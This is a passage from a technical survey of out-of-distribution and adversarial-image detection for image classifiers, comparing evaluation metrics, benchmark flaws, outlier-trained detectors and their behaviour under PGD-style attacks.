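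| Linear rule on all features | about 1,000 | 98.91 → 91.65 | 94.51 → 74.70 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear rule on all features performs best by a wide margin in the reported condition, but with unseen outliers it does worse than a score that wasn't fitted to any outliers.

The number of fitted weights can't be the whole explanation, because the neural network has over a hundred times as many as the linear rule on all features yet loses less than half as much AUROC. Lee and Kang attribute the loss to inputs that reveal which class an image is near. To test this, they gave the same kind of linear rule the Mahalanobis distances to all classes, once in class order and once sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but removes the information about which distance belongs to which class. It reduced the loss from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 points on CIFAR-100.

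For a linear rule, they also derive the size of the loss. Let Δ be the average displacement of an outlier dataset's features from those of the normal data, and θ the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other outlier datasets. Then

loss = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

on the scale d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), which stretches out values close to 100%. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If all outlier datasets lie in the same direction from the normal data, cos θ is 1 and a detector fitted to some of them loses nothing on the rest. The average cosine was 0.91 for class-blind inputs and 0.42 for inputs that reveal the class. On the ImageNet classifiers, the predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones.

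This qualifies the explanation from OD-test but doesn't refute it. In OD-test, the binary classifier had the most weights and also the most informative input, raw pixels, so the experiment couldn't separate the two causes. Lee and Kang's held-out condition was also easier than OD-test, because their detectors learned from four or five outlier datasets at once, and the drop in performance shrank as Lee and Kang added more datasets.

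When Lee and Kang chose the single constant on a separate validation dataset, performance differed by at most 0.02 points on either benchmark. Tuning one number may not always be safe, though. Their constant only balances two class-blind quantities, whereas ODIN's ε changes the image, and ODIN lost over 30 points when Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned it on house numbers.

### What accuracy and AUROC each hide

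A detector can have a perfect AUROC on new outliers and still have low accuracy in OD-test. Suppose normal images score between 0.1 and 0.4, and the validation outliers between 0.8 and 1. A cut-off of 0.6, halfway between the two groups, separates them perfectly. Now suppose the new outliers score between 0.45 and 0.55. They all score higher than every normal image, so AUROC is still 100%. But they all fall below the cut-off, so the detector misses them and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

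Accuracy alone also can't distinguish a useless score from an excellent one with the cut-off in the wrong place, because both can give a balanced accuracy of 50%. An engineer could fix a misplaced cut-off by moving it, but a useless score requires a different detector. Reporting AUROC next to accuracy shows which problem it is.

The comparison of ODIN and SNGP by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues contains a milder case. Besides the cut-off for a 5% FPR, they tried one that made the detector's two error rates equal on CIFAR-100, and kept it for the other outlier datasets. With this cut-off, ODIN missed only 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet images but wrongly flagged 19.6% of normal images, for a balanced accuracy of 90.0%. A cut-off matched to Tiny ImageNet would have given about 95%. SNGP's balanced accuracy with the CIFAR-100 cut-off was 90.3%, so ODIN no longer had a lead despite its higher AUROC.

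A poor choice of validation outliers can lower AUROC if tuning changes the score itself. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, reran the OD-test procedure with AUROC in place of accuracy. With AUROC, the maximum softmax probability has nothing to tune, so its result can't depend on the validation outliers. The results for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector again depended heavily on them, and no validation set was best for every target. For a Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100, resized scene photographs and Gaussian noise were among the best tuning sets when the target was Tiny ImageNet. When the target was Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), the best were MNIST and NotMNIST, which contain digits and letters.

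### The Area Under the Threshold Curve

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a measure that rewards a wide gap between normal and unusual scores, on the reasoning that a wide gap makes a misplaced cut-off less harmful. For a score between 0 and 1, plot the FPR against the cut-off, and plot the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of unusual inputs missed, in the same way. The Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC) is the mean of the areas under the two curves:

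AUTC = ½ (area under FPR + area under FNR)

A lower AUTC is better. A detector that scores every normal input 0 and every unusual input 1 has an AUTC of 0, and a random detector has an AUTC of 0.5.

The definition simplifies. The area under the FPR curve equals the mean score of the normal inputs, and the area under the FNR curve equals one minus the mean score of the unusual inputs. Therefore

AUTC = ½ (1 − (mean unusual score − mean normal score))

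For the eight inputs in the opening example, the means are 0.6 and 0.325, so AUTC is 0.3625. AUTC depends only on the difference between the two means, not on how widely the scores spread around them or how much the two sets of scores overlap.

This causes a problem in the experiment that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used to demonstrate the measure. All values in the table are percentages, and the last two columns compare the cut-off for a 5% FPR with the one chosen on CIFAR-100.

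| Detector and outliers | AUROC | AUTC | Missed at 5% FPR | Missed at CIFAR-100 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, Tiny ImageNet | 99.11 | 33.57 | 4.30 | 0.46 |
| SNGP, Tiny ImageNet | 97.38 | 26.42 | 14.11 | 3.19 |
| ODIN, LSUN | 97.89 | 35.21 | 11.40 | 1.88 |
| SNGP, LSUN | 99.09 | 16.13 | 5.02 | 0.89 |
| ODIN, SVHN | 89.90 | 40.41 | 50.92 | 17.00 |
| SNGP, SVHN | 99.06 | 18.32 | 4.95 | 0.77 |

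On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC but misses far more outliers at the same FPR. Its normal scores average only 0.03, which gives it a wide gap between the normal and outlier means, but too many Tiny ImageNet images also get low scores.

AUTC doesn't reliably predict sensitivity to the cut-off either. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that moving the cut-off changed performance most on the outliers with the highest AUTC, but this is true only within each detector, not between detectors. On Tiny ImageNet, moving the cut-off changed SNGP's miss rate by 10.9 points and ODIN's by 3.8, although SNGP had the lower AUTC.

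AUTC also changes when the scores are rescaled, as its designers acknowledge. In the eight-input example, squeezing all scores below 0.45 towards 0 and all scores above it towards 1 would improve AUTC from 0.36 to almost 0.25 without changing how the detector ranks the inputs. Comparing AUTC between two detectors with different kinds of score, such as ODIN and SNGP, is therefore of limited use. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend publishing the error rates at one cut-off alongside AUTC, and an engineer will probably find these error rates more useful.

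### How much evidence 308 triplets provide

Shafaei and colleagues drew 95% confidence intervals around their averages of 308 results. These results overlap heavily. Their counts fit a design with six source sets and nine outlier sets, in which four sources have eight possible outlier sets and two have seven:

pairs: 4 × 8 + 2 × 7 = 46
triplets: 4 × 8 × 7 + 2 × 7 × 6 = 308

Each method therefore produced only 46 fitted detectors, each tested six or seven times. A badly placed cut-off in one detector worsens several results at once. Results with the same source set also share an image classifier and normal test images.

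A standard formula gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. For n results in groups of size m, with correlation ρ between results in the same group, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Grouping by source set puts about 51 results in each group. Even a correlation of 0.1 within each group would reduce the 308 results to the equivalent of about 51 independent ones and make the confidence interval 2.5 times as wide. The correlation may well be higher, because accuracy was much better on simple source sets such as MNIST than on Tiny ImageNet.

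Shafaei and colleagues ran every compatible triplet, so their averages describe this benchmark without any sampling error from the choice of triplets. An interval is useful for predicting results on new datasets, and for that purpose they have six source sets. A method that beat another on all six would reach a p-value of 0.03 in a two-sided sign test, but one that won on only five would fall well short of significance at the usual 0.05 level. The small number of source sets casts little doubt on the binary classifier's fall from near-perfect accuracy to 68%, because the fall is so large, but it could cast doubt on a difference of two or three points between methods.

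An average over source sets can also hide that the best method differs between sets. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors for image-and-text models on seventeen normal datasets. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of normal images, each detector missed more than 80% of outliers on at least one dataset. When the normal data were bird photographs, MaxLogit, which uses an image's best match with any class name, missed 2% of outliers. MCM, which measures how far the best match stands out from the others, missed 23%. On ImageNet, MCM did better than MaxLogit.

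Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, adapt cross-validation to the same problem. They divide the outliers by class, so a detector never trains on a class that appears in its test. They evaluate detectors on more than one split of the data, but the results aren't independent. They warn that adding folds can make the estimate more variable, because the models then train on very similar data.

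### Normal images among the outliers

All of these protocols assume that the outlier datasets contain only outliers. *In or Out?* checked this for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes cover a large share of everyday objects, by inspecting 400 random images from each of the common outlier datasets. In Places, a set of scene photographs, 59.5% of the images contained an object from an ImageNet class. The figure was 57.0% in Species, a set of wildlife photographs, and 4.9% in OpenImage-O, which human labellers had filtered.

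Sometimes a whole class overlaps, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, the object appears by chance, as when a photograph of the sky includes a plane.

Mislabelled images in the outlier dataset can have a large effect on AUROC. Suppose a perfect detector scores all true outliers above all normal images, and treats the mislabelled images like any other normal image. If a share p of the outlier dataset is mislabelled, the detector's AUROC is 1 − p/2, which is about 70% on Places. A weaker detector could do better by failing to recognise the objects. The Tübingen researchers give the example of a picture of a flying fox with oranges behind it. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and accepted the picture, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it rejected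 the picture, which counted as correct.

OD-test probably has this problem to some extent. Shafaei and colleagues recommend datasets without shared labels, but CIFAR-10, STL10 and Tiny ImageNet all contain dogs. These three datasets form six overlapping pairs of source and outlier set, and the published counts imply that at most two were excluded. Some decisions counted as errors in OD-test may therefore be correct.

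Other faults make detection too easy. Techapanurak and colleagues found a two-pixel-wide black frame around the cropped Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images that many papers had used as outliers. Removing the frame from the LSUN images lowered ODIN's AUROC from 94.7% to 87.9% on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100.

The Tübingen researchers built a replacement called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they inspected every image themselves. They recommend publishing the results for each class along with the mean, which can hide classes where a detector fails almost completely. Their best detector, the Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often confused with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels.

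NINCO also includes 17 "unit tests", each a set of 400 simple synthetic images, such as plain black or white ones, that any good detector should reject. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of normal images, a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the synthetic images. These results are kept out of the average because a total failure on black images would barely change it, yet a covered or broken camera could easily produce such images. The Mahalanobis distance rejected every black, white and grey image on the vision transformer but accepted all of them on a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

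## Detectors trained on example outliers

The binary classifier that averaged 68% accuracy in OD-test detected new outliers poorly. In theory, though, no other kind of detector can do better on the outliers in its training data, because a classifier trained on both inliers and outliers approximates the likelihood ratio, the best possible score for separating them. This ratio is different for each kind of outlier, so a score learned from one kind may not detect another.

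### Why the likelihood ratio is the best score

Let p_n(x) be the density of normal inputs and p_u(x) the density of unusual ones. The likelihood ratio is

r(x) = p_u(x) / p_n(x)

Suppose detector A flags x whenever r(x) > τ, and detector B is any rival with an FPR no higher than A's. Write A(x) = 1 if A flags x and 0 otherwise, and define B(x) in the same way. Then for every input

(A(x) − B(x)) · (p_u(x) − τ p_n(x)) ≥ 0

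Where the ratio exceeds τ, the second bracket is positive and A(x) is 1, so the first bracket can't be negative. Everywhere else the second bracket is zero or negative and A(x) is 0, so the first bracket can't be positive. Integrating over all inputs turns the densities into rates:

TPR_A − TPR_B ≥ τ (FPR_A − FPR_B)

If the two detectors have the same FPR, the right-hand side is zero, so B can't catch more unusual inputs than A. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. The ratio is the number of unusual inputs caught per false alarm, so for any limit on false alarms, the best strategy is to flag the inputs with the highest ratios first.

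Paplhám and colleagues extend the argument to AUROC. The likelihood ratio has the highest TPR at every FPR, so its ROC curve is never below that of another score, and its AUROC is the highest possible. Any strictly increasing function of r(x) ranks the inputs identically and has the same AUROC.

### What a binary classifier learns

Train a classifier to output c(x), the probability that x is unusual, on data of which a share π is unusual. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an input x contributes on average

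−π p_u(x) log c(x) − (1 − π) p_n(x) log(1 − c(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to c(x) to zero gives the best output:

c(x) = π p_u(x) / (π p_u(x) + (1 − π) p_n(x)) = k r(x) / (1 + k r(x)), where k = π / (1 − π)

This rises with r(x), so a perfectly trained classifier ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood ratio does. The share of outliers in the training data changes the outputs but not their order.

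A real classifier is trained on limited data and may fall far short of this optimum. Even a perfect classifier learns the ratio only for the outliers it was trained on. Outliers from another source have a different density, which changes the numerator and therefore the optimal score.

### Outliers on the other side

One dimension is enough to show how badly this can go. Let normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the training outliers follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The logarithm of their ratio is

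log r(x) = −(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2 = 2x − 2

The best score is therefore x itself, or anything that rises with it. Now suppose that the outliers in deployment have mean −2 instead. A score that ignores direction, |x|, makes a useful comparison:

| Score | AUROC, outliers at +2 | Caught at 5% FPR | AUROC, outliers at −2 | Caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 92.1% | 64% | 7.9% | 0.01% |
| \|x\| | 85.5% | 52% | 85.5% | 52% |

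The score x is the best possible for outliers on the right, but it ranks outliers on the left below normal inputs in 92% of pairs. Lee and Kang's formula for a linear rule gives this loss exactly. The displacement has length 2 and the two kinds of outlier lie in opposite directions, so cos θ = −1 and the loss is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, which matches the detector's fall from 2 to −2 on their d′ scale.

Training on outliers from both sides would fix the problem. With equal numbers at +2 and −2, the ratio is proportional to e^(2x) + e^(−2x), which rises with |x|. But the classifier would have to be flexible enough to learn this. A logistic regression on x alone would have a weight of zero, because the two sides cancel out.

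The score |x| needs no example outliers, but it also relies on a guess that outliers lie far from the centre. If they clustered around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its AUROC would be 29.5%.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) makes this guess explicit for detectors that flag inputs with a low estimated density p_n(x). Uniform noise has the same density everywhere, so its likelihood ratio to normal data is proportional to 1/p_n(x). A perfect density model therefore ranks inputs in the same order as a perfect classifier trained to separate normal data from uniform noise. There is little reason to expect such a classifier to flag photographs of unfamiliar objects.

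In an experiment with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, a classifier trained against uniform noise detected new samples of the noise with an AUROC of 100% but averaged 45.9% on seven other outlier sets. PixelCNN++, the density model that sometimes did worse than guessing in OD-test, also detected the noise perfectly and averaged 57.1% on the others. Its AUROC against SVHN was only 7.1%. Although the two detectors are equivalent in theory, their scores differed a lot on individual datasets.

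### Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, uses a large and varied collection of outliers to stand in for those that might turn up later. It has no separate binary classifier. The image classifier trains on its normal labelled images and, at the same time, on the outliers, for which it should give all K classes the same probability. The loss is

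average over normal images of −log p(y | x) + λ × average over outliers of −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x)

where y is the correct class and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The detector then uses the maximum softmax probability, as in the 2016 baseline, and flags images for which it is low.

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what a perfectly trained classifier of this kind would output. Let u(x) be the output of an ideal binary classifier, the probability that x is unusual. Let q(x) be the probability of the most likely class if x is normal. The maximum softmax probability is then

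1/K + (1 − u(x)) · (q(x) − 1/K)

An image therefore counts as normal only if it looks unlike the training outliers and clearly belongs to one class. With ten classes, a photograph with u = 0.2 and q = 0.5 has a maximum probability of 0.42, while one with u = 0.5 and q = 0.95 has a maximum probability of 0.525. The binary classifier would rank the second photograph as more likely to be an outlier, but Outlier Exposure would rank the first as more likely.

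This ranking is worse than the likelihood ratio for the training outliers, but it may be better for new ones because q(x) does not depend on which outliers were in the training data.

### Which methods are equivalent

The same analysis covers several other methods. One adds a "background" class to the classifier and assigns all training outliers to it. Another, energy-based fine-tuning, uses the energy of the logits:

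E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ(x))

Fine-tuning pushes the energy below a level m_in on normal images and above a higher level m_out on outliers. The best achievable energy is m_in + u(x)(m_out − m_in), which is just a rescaled binary classifier. At their optimum, the methods rank inputs as follows:

| Method | Ranks inputs by |
|---|---|
| Binary classifier | u(x) |
| Ratio of two density models, one for each kind of data | u(x) |
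| Energy-based fine-tuning | u(x) |
| Background class, using its own probability | u(x) |
| Background class, using the top normal class | (1 − u(x)) · q(x), low = unusual |
| Outlier Exposure | (1 − u(x)) · (q(x) − 1/K), low = unusual |

The first four are equivalent to one another, but the last two aren't equivalent to them or to each other. The equivalence assumes perfect training on the same normal data and outliers, and an outlier density above zero over the whole input space.

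To see how much of this holds for real networks, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained most of the methods with the same network design and schedule. The training outliers came from OpenImages, a collection of nearly nine million photographs. None of the test outliers came from it, so these are held-out-source tests. The first three columns of AUROCs (%) are for CIFAR-10 as the normal data, and the last is for CIFAR-100:

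| Detector | Mean | SVHN | CIFAR-100 images | Mean, CIFAR-100 as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, maximum probability | 91.9 | 93.5 | 89.6 | 82.1 |
| Separate binary classifier | 89.0 | 96.4 | 58.6 | 84.3 |
| Binary classifier sharing a network with the image classifier | 92.5 | 98.8 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 93.2 | 96.9 | 76.9 | 88.7 |
| Background class, own probability | 95.0 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 88.4 |
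| Background class, top normal class | 97.2 | 98.9 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Shared binary classifier combined with class probability | 97.3 | 98.7 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 97.3 | 98.5 | 90.0 | 90.4 |

The last three methods all use both u(x) and q(x), and their results are almost identical. Over five training runs on CIFAR-10, their mean AUROCs were 97.3%, 97.2% and 97.3%, with standard deviations below 0.1 points. The methods that should all rank inputs by u(x) vary much more, with means from 89.0% to 95.0%, so they clearly did not all reach the same optimum in training.

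The separate binary classifier beats the ordinary classifier on SVHN but is 31 points worse on CIFAR-100, whose images look a lot like CIFAR-10 images and apparently not much like the training outliers. Adding the class probability removes this deficit. But even Outlier Exposure beats the ordinary classifier by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, and most of its advantage comes from outliers that are easier to distinguish from CIFAR-10.

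The choice of training outliers matters at least as much as the method. When trained with SVHN as the outliers, the shared binary classifier detected new SVHN images perfectly but had an AUROC of only 55.2% against CIFAR-100 images. The AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 68.3% with OpenImages and 94.8% with 80 Million Tiny Images. The last result is a weak test of detection on a new source because both CIFAR datasets were drawn from that collection, although the CIFAR images themselves were removed before training. Outlier Exposure depended less on the choice, with AUROCs of 88.3%, 90.0% and 94.8% for the same three training sets, in that order.

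Small technical differences between the datasets can also make training ineffective. If the normal images and the outliers have been resized with different interpolation methods, a binary classifier can learn to tell them apart by the resizing. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that such a classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but was useless on other outliers. Collections of prompts can differ in similar ways.

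Outlier Exposure can also fail to separate ambiguous in-distribution inputs from outliers, which the same researchers illustrate with one-euro coins. One side of the coin varies by country, and the other is common to all countries. A classifier trained to name the country can only assign equal probabilities to every country when it sees the common side. Outlier Exposure teaches it to do the same for a poker chip, so its score can't separate the two. A binary classifier could easily separate them, and so could a background class with either of its scores. For an unknown application, the researchers recommend multiplying 1 − u(x) by q(x), using either a background class or a shared binary classifier.

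A binary classifier can also learn from normal images that have no class labels. In one comparison, only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had labels. With cut-offs set to accept 95% of normal images, Outlier Exposure, which used only the labelled images, missed 86% of outliers, while the shared binary classifier, which used all the images, missed 28%.

### How much of the gain comes from recognising datasets

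The Outlier Exposure experiments used different datasets for training outliers and test outliers. Many other detectors are trained on one half of an outlier dataset and tested on the other half, as in the "reported" condition of Lee and Kang. This split prevents a detector from scoring well by memorising individual images, but the detector could still score well by learning to recognise the dataset.

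The unfitted score in their comparison is called VarRatio. If d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image to class c, then

s(x) = log(min over c of d_c) − log(variance over c of d_c)

When the test outliers came from a new dataset, the linear rule on all features lost about three quarters of its apparent gain over VarRatio on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, its gain disappeared and it did worse than VarRatio.

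The difference is larger at a fixed cut-off. When the cut-off flagged 5% of normal images, the linear rule on ImageNet missed 5.0% of outliers from the datasets used to train it and 35.3% of outliers from a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, it missed 26.2% and 79.8%, respectively.

The sorting experiment had suggested that detectors recognise a dataset by the classes its images resemble. Lee and Kang added a comparison of two detectors, each with 13 inputs and 13 fitted weights. One used class-blind summaries of the image, and the other used 13 random combinations of its features, which can reveal the class. On ImageNet, switching to a new dataset lowered the first detector's AUROC by 1.9 points and the second's by 10.9. The second also lost more on all 17 classifiers and network designs. By contrast, a neural network using the class-blind summaries had nearly the same AUROC on new datasets with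 153 weights (90.1%) as with about 540,000 (89.8%).

They also fitted a much simpler discriminant, a weighted sum of the two quantities in VarRatio. Trained on four of the five ImageNet outlier datasets and tested on the fifth, it averaged 89.35%, only 0.22 points above VarRatio. For these two quantities, then, training on real outliers barely improved detection of new ones.

Training on more varied outliers helps. On ImageNet, a linear rule on unsorted class distances had an AUROC of 84.8% on an unseen outlier dataset after training on one other outlier dataset, and 90.1% after training on four. The same rule on sorted distances was better at first but improved only from 88.3% to 88.9%. On CIFAR-100, the unsorted version was still worse after training on five datasets, at 76.1% against 80.0%.

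A score that uses no outliers can also fail. Without fine-tuning, the Energy score ranged from 52.5% to 90.4% AUROC over the 11 ImageNet classifiers. The lowest result came from a ResNet-50, while another ResNet-50 with a different training recipe reached 83.6%. The maximum softmax probability varied less, from 77.5% to 89.4%, and VarRatio ranged from 81.5% to 94.6%.

An engineer who chose Energy because it worked well on one network could end up with a nearly random detector on another. Testing on almost any sample of outliers would have exposed the problem here, because Energy's AUROC was close to 50% on all five datasets for the network where it failed. Outliers from the wrong source can be useful for checking a detector even if they are risky to train on.

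### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

*Position*, a paper on Capital One's research website, makes a more basic objection to detectors that rely on a classifier trained only on normal classes. A classifier trained on cats and dogs, for example, learns only what distinguishes them from each other. If an airplane happens to have one of those distinguishing features, the classifier may confidently call it a cat. According to the paper, some detectors mistake uncertainty about the class for a sign of an outlier, and others mistake distance in the classifier's feature space for one.

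A two-dimensional example shows how a classifier can be more confident on an outlier than on a normal input. Suppose cats are centred at (−1, 0) and dogs at (1, 0), equally common and with a variance of 1 in every direction. The ideal classifier gives "dog" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), where x is the horizontal coordinate. That probability is 99.8% at (3, 100), which is far from both classes, but only 50% at (0, 0), where normal inputs are most common. More training data wouldn't help, because this classifier is already optimal for telling cats from dogs.

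The paper argues that such errors are irreducible and identifies common settings where the detectors are ineffective. It also argues that larger models, more data, better estimates of the model's own uncertainty and Outlier Exposure do not fix the underlying mismatch.

Paplhám and colleagues provide some independent support. The likelihood ratio depends only on how common an input is in normal data and in unusual data, while a classifier's uncertainty also depends on how noisy the labels are. The researchers ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 images by OOD detection and by how well each method found inputs where the model's predictions were worse than they needed to be. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for outliers similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for less similar ones, so a method can be good at finding a model's avoidable errors without being good at finding outliers.

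The best defense of detectors that don't train on outliers is that the likelihood ratio needs a density for the outliers, which a binary classifier can learn only from the examples it has seen. The separate binary classifier trained by Bitterwolf and colleagues had an AUROC of only 58.6% on CIFAR-100 images, which differed from its training outliers. An ordinary classifier trained only on the normal classes reached 89.6%. VarRatio, which also relies on a classifier trained only on normal classes, did better on new CIFAR-100 outlier sets than the linear rule trained on real outliers.

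The objection is also too broad for Outlier Exposure, because u(x) is part of its score. But u(x) describes only the training outliers, and in the coin example the score does not depend on it at all.

The detector's purpose also matters. If it is meant to stop a classifier from making mistakes, the classifier's uncertainty is relevant, and Paplhám and colleagues note that the best score changes when detection is tied to the classifier's task. The position paper correctly says that a classifier's confidence doesn't guarantee protection against unfamiliar inputs. Training on example outliers doesn't guarantee it either, and has sometimes done much worse on outliers close to the normal data.

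## Adversarial images: one detector, many attacks

An attacker makes an adversarial image by starting from a normal image and changing it, usually step by step according to the classifier's output. Outliers such as the house-number photographs in SVHN, on the other hand, were collected without reference to a classifier. Many detectors compute their scores from the classifier's output, so the changes that make the classifier err can also give an adversarial image a more normal detection score.

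### When an attack raises confidence

FGSM, BIM and PGD typically try to increase the classifier's loss on the correct class y, which is −log p(y | x). If p_j is the probability of class j, the derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of class j is

p_j − 1 for the correct class, and p_j for every other class

Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.6 and two wrong classes have 0.3 and 0.1. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so the attack tends to push the correct class down and push the stronger wrong class up more than the weaker one. The loss also has no upper limit, so an attack that runs for a fixed number of steps can keep increasing it after the label changes, until the wrong class has a probability close to 1. An attack that stops soon after the label changes, as CW did in Capelli and colleagues' experiment, doesn't have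 this effect.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured the effect on 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers, using PGD at three strengths. At the weakest, 2/255, no pixel value could change by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. They compared confidence with a consistency score, which depends on how the prediction reacts to six mild changes: a rotation by two degrees, a little more brightness, a little more contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. If S is the share of the six versions that keep the original label, and D is the average change in the top probability, then

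consistency = ½ S + ½ (1 − D)

If five of the six versions keep the label and the top probability changes by 0.12 on average, consistency is 0.86. Low consistency counts as a sign of an unusual image. The score uses no attacked images for fitting. These were the AUROCs (%):

| Score | PGD 2/255 | PGD 4/255 | PGD 8/255 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 37.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 89.0 | 85.3 |
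| Energy | 36.6 | 10.6 | 2.2 | 88.9 | 85.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.3 | 80.0 | 87.5 | 88.9 | 80.1 |
| Consistency | 82.9 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| Consistency, noise only | 58.3 | 22.4 | 6.1 | 91.0 | 84.6 |
| Feature drift | 91.4 | 93.6 | 88.8 | 76.8 | 81.1 |

The maximum softmax probability works well on both sets of outliers, but under the strongest attack, an attacked image has a higher maximum probability than a clean one in about 98% of pairs. Flipping the sign of the score would fix the ranking for this attack but lower the AUROC on SVHN from 89.0% to 11.0%.

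Consistency beat the maximum softmax probability at every attack strength in all 42 runs, three per classifier, as Kalita and Singh had predicted before running the attacks. But its AUROC falls as the attack gets stronger, while that of the Mahalanobis distance rises. A stronger attack probably moves an image further into the wrong class, where mild changes are less likely to flip the label. It probably also moves the image further from the features of normal images, which increases the Mahalanobis distance. The results for consistency also depend on which mild changes are used. With noise alone, it was the best score in the table on SVHN but nearly as bad as softmax against the strongest attack.

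### Why small changes reveal an attack

Consistency takes seven runs of the classifier per image instead of one, so it should provide information that a single run lacks. Kalita and Singh derive a condition for this. Let γ be the gap between the highest logit and the second highest, and let Δ be the change in all the logits when, say, the image is blurred. For the label to flip, some other class must gain at least γ on the leading class. The difference between two entries of Δ is at most √2 times its length, so a flip requires

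γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

The ordinary output already contains γ, so consistency can add information only if the logits of the two groups of images move differently at the same γ.

This condition mostly fails on clean images. Kalita and Singh grouped images by γ and, within each group, tried to separate correct from incorrect predictions by how far the logits moved. The AUROC was 51.5%, barely better than guessing. As a result, consistency was on average worse than the maximum softmax probability at finding a classifier's mistakes on clean images.

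The last row of the table is for drift, which is how far an image's features move under the same six changes. Drift separates attacked from clean images with an AUROC of about 90%. PGD leaves an image with a large γ, but its features are easily moved. On outliers, drift does worse than the maximum softmax probability, by 12 points on SVHN and 4 on CIFAR-100.

The attacks in these comparisons don't take the detector into account. An attacker who knows the detector can lower the AUROCs sharply. Kalita and Singh found that such an attacker could reduce consistency to far below 50%, although few of the resulting images still fooled the classifier.

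### Ten attacks on four networks

If each score fails on different attacks, a combination may fail less badly. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) combined three scores in *TriScore*: a version of energy, an estimate of the smallest change in the features that would alter the decision, and the consistency of the predictions when the image is mirrored or cropped. They fitted the combination to at most 5,000 normal images, without outliers or attacks, so TriScore is a threshold-based detector.

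Each of the three signals is first converted to a number z_j of standard deviations above its mean on normal images. Let r_j be the amount by which z_j exceeds a threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The threshold is the 90th percentile of normal images for energy and the 70th for the other two. The signals then receive weights

w_j = exp(r_j / 0.6) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ / 0.6)

and the score is the weighted sum of the z_j. Suppose two signals are exactly average and the third is 3 standard deviations above its mean and 2 above its threshold. The third signal then has a weight of 0.93, and the score is 2.8. A plain average would have been 1.0, which might not stand out from normal images.

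Gursoy and Mansard tested TriScore and 15 other detectors on four ImageNet classifiers: two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). The ten attacks included FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, CW, several versions of PGD, and Square, which only needs to query the classifier. The table gives the mean AUROC (%) over the ten attacks, with the standard deviation across attacks in brackets. GEN measures a kind of entropy in the class probabilities, and PRO searches around each image for the small change that most reduces the image's score.

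| Network | TriScore | GEN | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.1 (3.5) | 55.5 (7.4) | 60.4 (4.3) |
| RegNet | 72.0 (3.1) | 70.2 (2.8) | 71.1 (3.3) |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.1 (5.5) | 62.0 (6.6) | 59.4 (3.6) |
| Swin-T | 65.9 (4.5) | 65.4 (5.5) | 63.2 (3.1) |

TriScore had the best mean on every network, but its lead over the runner-up was only 0.5 to 1.7 points, which is too small to interpret without an estimate of sampling error. Its results varied less across attacks than GEN's on three networks, but PRO's varied less than TriScore's on both transformers. A small spread is only useful if the mean is high, since random guessing would also produce almost no spread.

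TriScore had the highest AUROC in 27 of the 40 combinations of attack and network. Some of its leads were tiny, such as 0.01 points over GEN on masked PGD for RegNet. The 40 results are also not all separate, because TriScore's AUROCs on AutoAttack and APGD-CE differ by less than 0.1 points on every network. APGD-CE is a version of PGD, and AutoAttack is a sequence of attacks that starts with versions of PGD. TriScore sometimes lost by a large margin. On the Square attack for Swin-T, it reached 65.2%, while a detector called DICE reached 72.5%.

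TriScore is the best detector here, but it is still weak. With the cut-off set low enough to catch 95% of attacked images, it would also flag 71% of normal images on RegNet and 89% on ResNet-50. On ViT-B/16, its AUROC was 54.0% against both CW and DeepFool, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

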